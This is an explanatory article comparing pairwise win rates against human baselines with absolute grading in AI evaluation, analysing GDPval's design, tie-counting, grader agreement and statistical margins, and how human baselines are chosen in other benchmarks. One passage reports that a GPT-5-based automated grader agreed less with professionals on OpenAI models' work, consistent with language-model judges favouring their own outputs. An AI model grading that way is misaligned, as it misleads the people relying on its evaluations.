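# Pairwise Comparison Against Human Baselines and Absolute Grading in AI Capability Evaluation

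## What a win rate and an absolute score each measure

Pairwise comparison and absolute grading both measure how capable an AI system is. In a pairwise comparison, a grader compares the system's work with someone else's on the same task and picks the better one, and the evaluators report how often the system won. In absolute grading, a grader scores the system's work alone against a fixed standard. Both results appear in announcements of new models, in AI companies' policies for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and in forecasts of when AI will match people at their jobs. They are easy to confuse because both are usually percentages, but the same outputs can do well on one and badly on the other.

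Pairwise comparison and absolute grading both need a task, an output, a grader and a reference to judge the output against. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026), a task is one test that specifies what the model receives and what counts as success. Evaluators have the model attempt the same task several times, because its outputs vary between runs, and they call every attempt a trial. The grader may be a person, a program, or a language model, which is then called a model judge.

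The two methods judge an output against different references. For a win rate, the reference is another output, called the baseline. If people produced it, it is a human baseline, and readers need to know who those people were and under what conditions they worked. For an absolute score, the reference is an answer key, a test program or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually with points.

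More exactly, the win rate is the probability that a grader prefers the model's output to the baseline output on the same task. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write it as an average:

*Win rate = the average, over tasks x, model outputs y and baseline outputs y₀, of P(grader prefers y to y₀ on task x)*

The evaluator chooses the tasks and both competitors, but not the preferences, which come from whichever people or model judges do the comparing. A model's win rate is therefore specific to the tasks, the baseline and the graders, and changing any of them can change the number even if the model stays the same.

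Zhang and Ranganath also prove a stronger result. Suppose an evaluator has only comparisons and wants a number that rises with the grader's chance of preferring the model's output and weights every task, output and baseline by how often it occurs. That number has to be a win rate or the same average of some increasing function of the preference probabilities. They study training models on preferences, but the result seems to carry over to capability testing. To get a level of quality from comparisons, an evaluator has to add an assumption about where the preferences come from.

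The formula doesn't account for ties, though many evaluations allow them. If a model wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40, its win rate is 40% if ties count as losses, 60% if they count as wins, and 50% if they are split equally. Defining parity with the human baseline as a 50% win rate assumes the equal split.

An absolute score is a judgement of one output by itself. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a mapping from a task and a single response to a number on a predefined scale, such as 1 to 7. Evaluators often set a pass mark, the lowest score that counts as acceptable, and report the share of tasks passed. In software, grading can be fully automated. Anthropic gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from Python projects. A program runs the project's tests, and a solution passes only if it fixes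 the failing tests without breaking the others.

Some evaluations combine the two approaches by adding a human reference line to an absolute test. People take the same test as the model, graders hold everyone to the same standard, and the evaluators report the human score beside the model's. Readers can then compare the scores, although no grader has compared the two pieces of work side by side. An absolute score is hard to interpret without a reference point like this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends human baselines as a way to tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

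### Ten tasks, graded both ways

In an invented example, an older and a newer model each write the same ten short legal memos. Each memo has a true quality from 0 to 100, which graders measure without error, and the pass mark is 70. The older model competes with trainees, three of whom happen to know their topic very well. The newer model competes with specialists.

| Task | Older model | Trainee | Result for model | Newer model | Specialist | Result for model |
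|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 66 | win, pass | 84 | 91 | loss, pass |
| 2 | 62 | 55 | win, fail | 78 | 86 | loss, pass |
| 3 | 58 | 51 | win, fail | 90 | 88 | win, pass |
| 4 | 81 | 72 | win, pass | 73 | 82 | loss, pass |
| 5 | 65 | 60 | win, fail | 86 | 93 | loss, pass |
| 6 | 71 | 92 | loss, pass | 81 | 89 | loss, pass |
| 7 | 49 | 44 | win, fail | 75 | 80 | loss, pass |
| 8 | 66 | 63 | win, fail | 88 | 94 | loss, pass |
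| 9 | 55 | 85 | loss, fail | 92 | 87 | win, pass |
| 10 | 76 | 95 | loss, pass | 79 | 85 | loss, pass |
| **All** | mean 65.7 | mean 68.3 | 7 wins, 4 passes | mean 82.6 | mean 87.5 | 2 wins, 10 passes |

The older model has a win rate of 70%, with no ties, but six of its ten memos are unusable. The newer model has a win rate of 20%, but a law firm could send out every memo it wrote. Ranking the models by these win rates would put them in the wrong order, since the newer model writes the better memo on nine of the ten tasks when the two are compared directly.

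### What each number leaves out

A win rate doesn't show how large each win or loss is. The older model beats the trainees in seven of ten comparisons, but it wins by only 3 to 9 points and loses the other three by 19 to 30, so its average score is lower than theirs. Its pass rate only matches the human reference line, since the model and the trainees each pass four tasks. All three results are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The win rate is appropriate if a client will only ever pick the better of two memos, but not if one terrible memo can lose a case.

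A win rate also changes when the baseline changes. Suppose the evaluators keep every model output in the table but swap the human baselines. The pass counts stay the same, but the newer model's win rate rises from 20% against the specialists to 80% against the trainees, and the older model's falls from 70% against the trainees to zero against the specialists.

Pass counts depend on the pass mark. The older model passes seven tasks with a pass mark of 60 and two with a pass mark of 75. Pass counts also don't show how far a score is from the pass mark. Scores of 49 and 66 both count as failures when the mark is 75, though evaluators can still check the underlying scores.

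An absolute score also depends on how strictly the grader uses the scale. If a stern grader takes five points off every score, the older model passes two tasks instead of four, but it still wins seven comparisons because its rivals lose the same five points. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern with real model judges. The scores they gave to single responses shifted a good deal with the language of the response, while the order of good and bad responses within a language mostly held. One judge scored the better chat response at least as high as the worse one in 93% of English pairs and 91% of Russian ones. A pass mark based on the English scores could therefore represent a different standard in Russian. This supports the advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for all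 the models in a comparison.

Judges seem to score more reliably when they can see a second response. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, had model judges score responses either singly or in pairs, using the same detailed rubrics. When the judges scored responses in pairs, their accuracy at identifying the one people preferred improved by up to 18%.

But comparison can also lead judges to report a difference in quality where there is none. Tripathi and colleagues showed four language models pairs of responses that followed every formatting instruction equally well and differed only in style; one might be more assertive, for example, or wordier. When the models scored the responses separately from 1 to 7, the two scores were identical in 85% to 93% of pairs. When the models were asked which response followed the instructions better and were allowed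 to declare a tie, they did so in only 2% to 7% of pairs. Part of the gap probably comes from the scale, since two faultless responses should both score 7. Even so, a win rate based on these verdicts would show a preference between responses that were equally good on the criterion the judges were given.

Ten tasks are too few to make either number reliable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates benchmark accuracy, the share of correct outputs on one fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, the share expected across the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to win rates. A grader who picked winners by tossing a fair coin would give the older model seven or more wins out of ten about 17% of the time.

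### Where the two methods come from

The theory of comparison comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he started from the fact that the same judge, shown the same two specimens twice, may choose differently. He treated the perceived excellence of each specimen as fluctuating around a typical value, and calculated the distance between two specimens' typical values from how often one beat the other. In the simplest version of his law, a specimen that wins 70% of the time lies about 0.74 units above its rival, where one unit is the standard deviation of the impressions that a single specimen makes.

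Real graders disagree more often when two memos are close in quality, so the win rate over repeated comparisons gives some information about the margin, which a single verdict omits. In the ten-task example, repetition would add nothing because the graders are perfectly consistent and a memo of quality 90 beats one of 88 every time. Edward Thorndike's earlier handwriting scales assumed that differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, argued that this holds only if the specimens are all equally ambiguous, so two win rates of 70% may reflect different gaps in quality.

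Thurstone's scale also had an arbitrary zero. The analyst picked one specimen as the origin and measured the rest from there, so one page of handwriting could score well above another even if both were illegible.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative of Thurstone's model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already applied the same idea to chess in 1929. Bradley came to the problem through taste testing, and in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) he recommends the method for experiments that have no natural measuring scale. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three different diets. Their pooled verdicts show little difference between the diets. Pork from one diet won 8 of its 20 comparisons, but this 40% win rate didn't reflect either judge's preferences, since one preferred that pork in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other in 7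 of 10.

Researchers brought pairwise comparison to British examinations in the 1990s, first in language testing and then, as *Rank ordering and paired comparisons* recounts, on the old question of whether different examination boards hold students to the same standard. Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, wanted to replace marking altogether. Examiners would look at two scripts and say which was better. A harsh examiner is harsh to both, so the examiner's personal standard cancels out. Pollitt also borrowed an argument from the psychologist Donald Laming, who held that "there is no absolute judgment." On this view, an examiner who grades an essay against a written description is really comparing it with other essays, remembered or imagined, and each examiner remembers different ones. This is a serious objection to grading by impression, but a much weaker one to grading by a program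 that runs software tests.

But Pollitt also needed a fixed standard, so he proposed mixing scripts from previous years into the comparisons to align each year's results with the existing grades. In *Paired Comparison Methods*, Bramley (2007) reviewed about a decade of studies comparing examination boards that lacked such a link. The studies could detect that one board's scripts were better than another's, but they could not relate the difference to marks, so nobody could tell whether it was big enough to matter for a grade boundary. Examiners have not settled whether comparison should replace marking, and in March 2026 Walland and Benton were still exploring that option for essays in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*.

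Language models brought the problem back in a new form, because a chatbot's open-ended answer has no answer key. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, two widely used chatbot evaluations, rank models by pairwise preference. Such evaluations usually compare a model with another model, but GDPval, a set of workplace tasks, compares it with a human professional. GDPval's public leaderboard shows the model's wins both with and without ties, according to the research group Epoch AI.

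## How a blind comparison with professional work is run

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how close AI models come to matching the work of experienced professionals. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), which guided the choice of occupations.

### From occupation to task

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose the five occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Retail trade supplied only four, so the total is 44. To identify computer-based occupations, they took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had the language model GPT-4o label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by each task's relevance,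 importance and frequency. The 44 occupations range from lawyers and registered nurses to film editors and concierges, and workers in them earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

GDPval leaves out physical work and any task that needs proprietary software, personal data or conversation with other people. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O\*NET's list of occupations, as GDPval does, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models pay off most. Their own benchmark includes chip design and quantitative trading and skips government, real estate and insurance. That is a good argument if the aim is to track the most advanced uses of AI. For studying office work in general, GDPval's spread is an advantage, although its 220 public tasks cover only 208 of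 the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that its creators counted.

OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in the occupation and an average of 14. It accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each professional wrote tasks based on real work, usually with reference files attached, and supplied a finished deliverable for each task to serve as the human baseline. In an example from OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), a manufacturing engineer must design a jig that lets one worker instead of two test the cable-spooling gear on a mining truck, and submit a PDF with snapshots of the 3D design.

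Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer from the same occupation checked that a colleague could complete the task with the information provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a public set of 220, five per occupation. The professionals estimated that these tasks took them 404 minutes on average, or almost seven hours.

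### From task to headline number

The grader, a second professional from the same occupation, reads the request and the reference files, ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, and writes a justification. The ranking shows whether each model deliverable was judged better than, as good as, or worse than the first professional's. The task writers also wrote detailed scoring rubrics, which OpenAI says made the grading more consistent, so the graders had some help from a fixed standard even though the headline result is a win rate.

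The evaluators collected three attempts at every task from each model, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of professional time, roughly one person's working year.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result at launch. Its deliverables won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons, compared with 38.8% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.

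Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company's announcements of *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) contain no newer win rate against professionals. The July announcement has only Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval run by the firm Artificial Analysis.

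The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 38.8% to 84.9% under test conditions that varied. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had tools that GPT-5 lacked. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* compares the new model at its highest reasoning setting with GPT-5.2 at a slightly lower one. OpenAI specified human judges for the December results but did not say who graded the April ones. These differences probably explain only a small part of the 46-point rise, but they make small gaps between neighbouring models hard to interpret.

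### How often the graders agree

Agreement between two professionals who graded the same deliverable averaged 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the professional's work. They then calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between the two graders' scores, so opposite preferences counted as 0 and a preference paired with a tie counted as 0.5.

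OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to make the test cheaper. It agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, about five points below the rate at which professionals agreed with each other. Two graders tossing fair coins would agree half the time, and the automated grader's margin above that level is about three quarters of a second professional's.

The agreement expected by chance also depends on the model. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 12.5%. If two graders each preferred its work at random 12.5% of the time and never declared a tie, they would agree on 78% of comparisons. The researchers found the most agreement on the weakest models and attributed it to how easily graders could tell those models' work from a professional's. That is plausible, but higher chance agreement on weak models would produce part of the same pattern. The researchers considered the usual chance-corrected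 statistics less applicable because their scores are ordered, although one of these statistics, Krippendorff's alpha, has a version for ordered scores.

The automated grader's verdicts matched the professionals' less well on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models tend to favour their own outputs. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Some of these required internet access, and three required running software in languages other than Python. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental service but still recommended human experts.

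### Three ways to count a tie

Counting ties as successes can make a losing record look like a winning one. A model that wins 40% of its comparisons, ties 15% and loses 45% scores 55% if ties count as successes, 47.5% if they are split equally, and 40% if they count as losses.

GDPval's headline figure uses the most generous of these conventions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives figures for wins and for wins or ties, and the tie shares and equal splits below are calculated from them.

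| | Wins only | Ties | Wins or ties | Ties split equally | OpenAI's "no ties" figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40% | 15% | 55% | 47.5% | |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 38.8% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 70.9% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 67.6% |

The headline measure rose by 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, with 14 points coming from clear wins and more than half of the rise from extra ties. The two versions of GPT-5.2 are only 3 points apart on this measure, but the Pro version has 10 points more clear wins.

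OpenAI does not explain how it got its "no ties" figure. Discarding the ties would give GPT-5.2 Thinking 63.1%, so that is probably not the method. The published 61.0% is closer to the result of splitting the ties equally, as one would expect if graders had to name a winner and divided the close cases about evenly.

Counting ties together with wins also raises the parity line, to 50% plus half the share of ties. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called 21% of comparisons ties, each professional would win or tie about 61% of the time. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster on *GDPval* nevertheless compares a score of roughly 74% wins or ties with a "50% parity line".

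GPT-5.2 Thinking is also above that line, so OpenAI's description of it as performing "at or above a human expert level" holds for this test. GPT-5.5 is almost certainly above it as well. OpenAI gave no separate figure for ties, but GPT-5.5's wins-or-ties score of 84.9% would fall below parity only if ties made up more than 70% of all comparisons. When the test launched, every model was below parity however ties were counted, because even the best one lost more than half of its comparisons.

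### What else moves the win rate

The comparisons were not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone, because editing them would have changed the work under test. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognised a model's work might mark it down out of distrust, or mark it up because they were impressed that a machine had produced it, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Evaluators could test how well the blinding worked by asking graders to guess which deliverable came from a model.

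GPT-5 had the highest win rate on plain-text deliverables, while Claude Opus 4.1 led on every other type, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Graders particularly liked Claude's formatting and layout, but GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude's overall lead at launch was therefore partly due to how many tasks asked for a formatted file, though format may not be the whole reason, because different occupations produce different kinds of file. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

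OpenAI's instructions to its own model also affected the results. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, so the researchers wrote a general prompt telling it to convert each document to images, check every page for cut-off text and overlapping graphics, avoid unusual characters, and keep its covering message to four sentences. With this prompt, the model looked at images of its deliverables in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

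The model's win rate rose by five percentage points, although the prompt taught it no more law or accounting. The gain therefore isn't evidence of greater professional knowledge, but a client would still be right to prefer the report without black squares. The win rate measures which package a professional prefers, and it combines substance and presentation in a single percentage.

The tasks are also unusually complete, with graders rating 89% of the public ones as well specified. The model gets one attempt and can't ask questions or revise after feedback. In an experiment reported in an appendix, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task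 set, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to the main results, but it suggests that the headline result overstates how well a model would do with the brief, half-explained requests that people often get at work.

### How bad the losing work was

A loss may mean that the model's deliverable was useless or merely that the professional's was better. To find out which, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts in the same occupations rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for dangerous or harmful work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. In about 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. The remaining ratings, close to half, were "acceptable but subpar", meaning a client could use the work but the professional's was stronger.

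These ratings are the closest GDPval comes to absolute grading, and they are much more favorable to the model than the win rate. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the sample is typical, its deliverable was unfit for use in about 18% of all comparisons, including about 2% where it was catastrophic, and usable in the remaining 82% or so. That estimate is optimistic in one respect, since it assumes that every deliverable that won or tied was usable, and a poor deliverable can still beat a poor human one.

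This difference matters for the researchers' estimate of how much time GPT-5 could save. They imagine a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and redoes the whole task if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

*model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time*

where *w* should be the chance that the model's work is good enough. For *w* they used the win rate of 39%. With under 5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 404 for the professional, the total comes to about 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Replacing the win rate with the rough 82% of usable work brings the total down to about 186 minutes and the speed-up to nearly 2.2. The researchers' version assumes that a professional would throw away any deliverable that was worse than their own, including the acceptable ones. Neither version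 includes the cost of a catastrophic error that the reviewer fails to notice, which could outweigh the savings in medicine or law.

### How much 220 tasks can settle

If a model's 1,980 comparisons were all independent, the 95% margin of error around its 47.6% win rate would be 1.96 × √(0.476 × 0.524 / 1,980), or about 2.2 percentage points.

But the nine comparisons for each task all involve the same request and the same professional's deliverable. If that professional did poor work, the model will probably win most of the nine, and if the task needs a skill the model lacks, it will probably lose most of them. Extra grades therefore add information about that task but very little about how the model would do on a new one.

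Statisticians measure the dependence between comparisons that share a task with a correlation, ρ. Nine comparisons on one task then provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation within a task | Equivalent independent comparisons | 95% margin around 47.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (repeats are fully independent) | 1,980 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.3 (an illustration) | about 580 | ±4.1 points |
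| 1 (repeats add nothing) | 220 | ±6.6 points |

The true correlation must be above zero, because graders agree more often than they would by chance, and below one, because they often disagree. If it is 0.3, the interval for Claude Opus 4.1's win-or-tie rate is about 43.5% to 51.7%, so the launch result is consistent with the model winning or tying half the time on similar tasks.

More graders would not reduce the margin much. With a correlation of 0.3, it would still be 3.6 points even with an unlimited number of grades for each of the 220 tasks. Grading all 1,320 tasks in the full set once each would reduce it to 2.7 points and take a third fewer comparisons than OpenAI used. Repeated grading is more useful if only these 220 tasks matter, because then the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. NIST makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy across similar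 questions. It also applies to the published confidence intervals for grader agreement. The researchers calculated those by resampling the grades within each deliverable but not the tasks, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

The margin of error is much wider for individual occupations because each has only five public tasks. With the same correlation of 0.3, a 50% win rate on tasks for lawyers or pharmacists has a margin of about 27 points, so the chart of win rates by occupation can show only very large differences reliably.

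Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than their separate margins imply, because all the models attempt the same tasks and are compared with the same human deliverables. Subtracting one model's result from another's on each task cancels some of the luck in the choice of tasks. Without task-level results, the 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is too small to show which model is better. If OpenAI graded both models as it did the launch models, each score has a margin of about 3 points at a correlation of 0.3.

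## Which people, and which of their work, the model is compared with

GDPval's human baseline for each task is one deliverable from one experienced professional. If the deliverables had come from recent graduates, or had each been the best of five, the same model outputs would have had a different win rate. Anyone who builds a human baseline has to decide who does the work, which of their attempts count, and how much time, money and help they get.

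### Novices, professionals and specialists

The choice of people depends on the claim the evaluators want to make. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compares small language models with 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China. Each of the 1,737 questions was answered by six students, and the baseline is the average share who picked the reference answer. The students had similar training, so readers know roughly what level the score represents, but a model that beats them may still be worse than a psychiatrist.

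*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes comparing the system with a much broader group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the percentage of them it outperforms. The group is broad because AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. This comparison suits tests of memory or attention but not professional work. Only about one American adult in 200 is a lawyer, so a model could draft contracts better than 99% of adults but worse than most lawyers.

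Many evaluations of AI agents compare them with skilled professionals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, uses people with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) sought a stronger baseline for *TasteVal*, which tests how well models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting.

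Job titles and self-descriptions are imperfect guides to skill. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a study of reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), therefore picks its top human group by performance in an earlier study. On a seven-point scale of understanding, agents built on leading models averaged 5.20 on one program, while these people averaged 6.70. On another program, the agents averaged 5.07 and the people 5.50. Choosing by performance excludes self-described experts who do badly, but it also includes people who did well by luck, so the human scores may be somewhat higher than the same people would reach on a second attempt.

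### One person, the median or the group

When several people have done the same task, the way evaluators combine their results can matter as much as who they are. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. The typical person scores 70%, a majority vote scores 78%, and the group scores 97% if it gets credit whenever at least one person is right. OpenAI reported both a consensus and a median expert score when it tested the model o1 on biology.

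In a 2025 mathematics contest, whether the model beat the humans depended on how the human score was calculated. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes how about forty strong mathematicians and students formed eight teams and worked on 23 questions from the FrontierMath benchmark. The average team solved 19% of the questions, while the teams together solved 35%, counting every question that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, then a leading model, solved 22%, which was less than one question above the average team and clearly below the combined score.

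The 35% figure overstates human performance, because nobody without the answer key could have known which team's answer to submit. Epoch AI also points out that the teams had eight attempts between them while the model had one. But 19% is probably too low as a measure of expert ability, since no team had a specialist in each of the four advanced subjects. Epoch AI's estimate for the contest was 20% to 30%, a range that includes the model's score.

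The same distinction applies to claims that people can solve 100% of a benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that come without instructions. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, describes every game as solvable because at least two members of the public beat it. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. That percentage is the better guide to how likely one person from the panel would be to solve one game.

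### How the spread of human work changes the win rate

Even if evaluators settle on the average professional, the win rate also depends on how much professionals' work varies. Suppose the quality of the model's work follows a normal distribution with mean μ_model and standard deviation σ_model, and the human work follows another with mean μ_human and standard deviation σ_human. If the two vary independently, the difference between them is also normal, and the model wins whenever the difference is above zero. Its win rate is

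*P = Φ((μ_model − μ_human) / √(σ_model² + σ_human²))*

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. When the two means are equal, the fraction is zero and the win rate is 50%.

When the average gap between the model and people stays the same, a more variable human baseline moves the win rate closer to 50%. If scores are normally distributed, a model that scores 5 points higher than people on average wins 76% of comparisons when both have a standard deviation of 5. Raising the human standard deviation to 15 lowers the win rate to 62%. For a model that scores 5 points lower than people, the same change raises the win rate from 24% to 38%. A carelessly recruited, more variable baseline can therefore make a weak model look closer to human performance and a strong model's lead look smaller. Random grading errors have the same effect because they add variance to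 the comparisons.

Human work varies partly because some people are better than others and partly because each person has good and bad days. A win rate on single tasks reflects both kinds of variation, but a percentile based on a long test mostly averages out the second. Suppose people's average quality has a standard deviation of 5, each person's work varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 15, and the model's work varies by the same amount. A model whose average is 10 points above the typical person's will beat a random person's work on 68% of tasks. Over a long enough test, it will outscore about 98% of people. Burnell and colleagues' percentiles could therefore look much more impressive than a GDPval-style win rate for the same model.

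The formula assumes that the quality of the model's work varies independently of the quality of the human's. This is doubtful if a hard task lowers both. The difference between them then varies less than the formula implies, so the true win rate is further from 50% than the calculated one.

### The best of several attempts

Evaluators often collect several pieces of human work and compare the model's work with a good one. This can change the win rate a great deal, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate when the model's work has the same distribution of quality as the people's.

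If one piece of the model's work and one piece by each of three people all come from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the model beats the best of the three people 25% of the time. More generally, the model beats the k-th best of N people if its work ranks among the top k of the N + 1 pieces, and the probability of this is k/(N + 1).

| Human work in the comparison | Win rate of an equally good model |
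|---|---|
| A random person's | 50% |
| The median of nine people's | 50% |
| The best of three | 25% |
| The best of ten | 9% |
| The second-best of ten | 18% |
| A random draw from the top three of ten | 18% |

The last row is the average of 1/11, 2/11 and 3/11. These results require only that ties are negligible, not that quality is normally distributed. If quality is normally distributed, a model has to be a little over 0.8 standard deviations better than the average person to win half its comparisons with the best of three.

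Comparing a model with the best of several people's work lowers its win rate less if evaluators pick that work with a noisy score and a fresh grader then makes the comparison. If half of the variation in the selection score is error, an equally good model beats the top-scoring work of three about 33% of the time, instead of the 25% expected with an error-free score. If the score is pure noise, the selection is random and the win rate is 50%. But if evaluators use the same noisy score both to pick the best human work and to compare it with the model, the full effect remains, because the work's score still includes the error that helped it get picked.

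TasteVal is close to the best-of-three case. It had 24 experts for eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. They measured how much computing the model needed to match that attempt, rather than a win rate, but a model equal to the typical expert would still usually fall short. This makes the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 more impressive. It needed less than half as much computing as the best expert, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for the ratio of the expert's computing to the model's.

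After releasing *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize changed which human player it compares AI systems with. The benchmark scores a system by the number of actions it takes on each level of a game, relative to a human baseline from about ten players. The baseline was originally the second-best player, whom an equally good player would beat about 18% of the time. ARC Prize found that on at least one level, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess could put the lowest action count out of reach. One lucky player could therefore set a baseline that reasoning alone could not meet. ARC Prize switched to the median player in April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

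That median covers only people who completed the level. Ten people played the public game labelled ar25, and five finished its last level. The baseline there is the third-fastest of the five, which makes it the third-best of all ten. A new player of the same ability as the group would beat it about 27% of the time. So on hard levels, "median human" is a stricter standard than it sounds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, a result that is stronger given this stricter standard.

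Dropping failed attempts also affects METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. On the longer tasks in METR's original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. METR estimates a task's length from the successful attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look too short, since slower people are more likely to give up or run out of time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but changes their doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Human baselines therefore affect estimates of how capable models are more than estimates of how fast they are improving, at least if the same bias affects all the models about equally.

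### Time, pay and the use of AI

The FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours for 23 questions, or about 50 minutes of one person's time per question if teammates divided the questions among themselves. Epoch AI thought it very possible that the teams would have done substantially better with more time. The winners received $1,000 and most participants $150. ARC Prize paid its players about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. Most of their pay therefore did not depend on how well they played, and people with little reason to try hard set a low baseline.

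A budget that is equal in hours or computing may not be equal in money. Jaffe and Sherburn limited both experts and models to 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly because of the expert's salary. For the cost of one expert run, the model could have made about 30 attempts and submitted the best. Comparing them at equal cost would be useful to a laboratory deciding whom to hire, but it is a weaker measure of who has better judgement in a single attempt.

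Whether people may use AI changes what the comparison measures. Epoch AI allowed its teams to use the internet but not generative AI. Jaffe and Sherburn's ban was narrower. Their experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, but a model wrote and ran the code for them, as it did for the AI systems under test. This isolates skill at designing and interpreting experiments, but it makes the experts work in an unusual way.

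*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems build and improve agents for business users, instead let its human participants, two per task, use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. It compared their work with that of an agent running the same model. On most tasks, the agent did worse than the better of the two human attempts. This shows that a skilled person can still improve on what Opus 4.8 does by itself, but not how well the person would have done without it. The sample is also small.

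### What evaluators report about their baselines

Readers can allow for these choices only if evaluators report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, and the time and resources they had. For full credit, it should also report how it recruited and motivated them, how long they actually spent, and how uncertain their scores are. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

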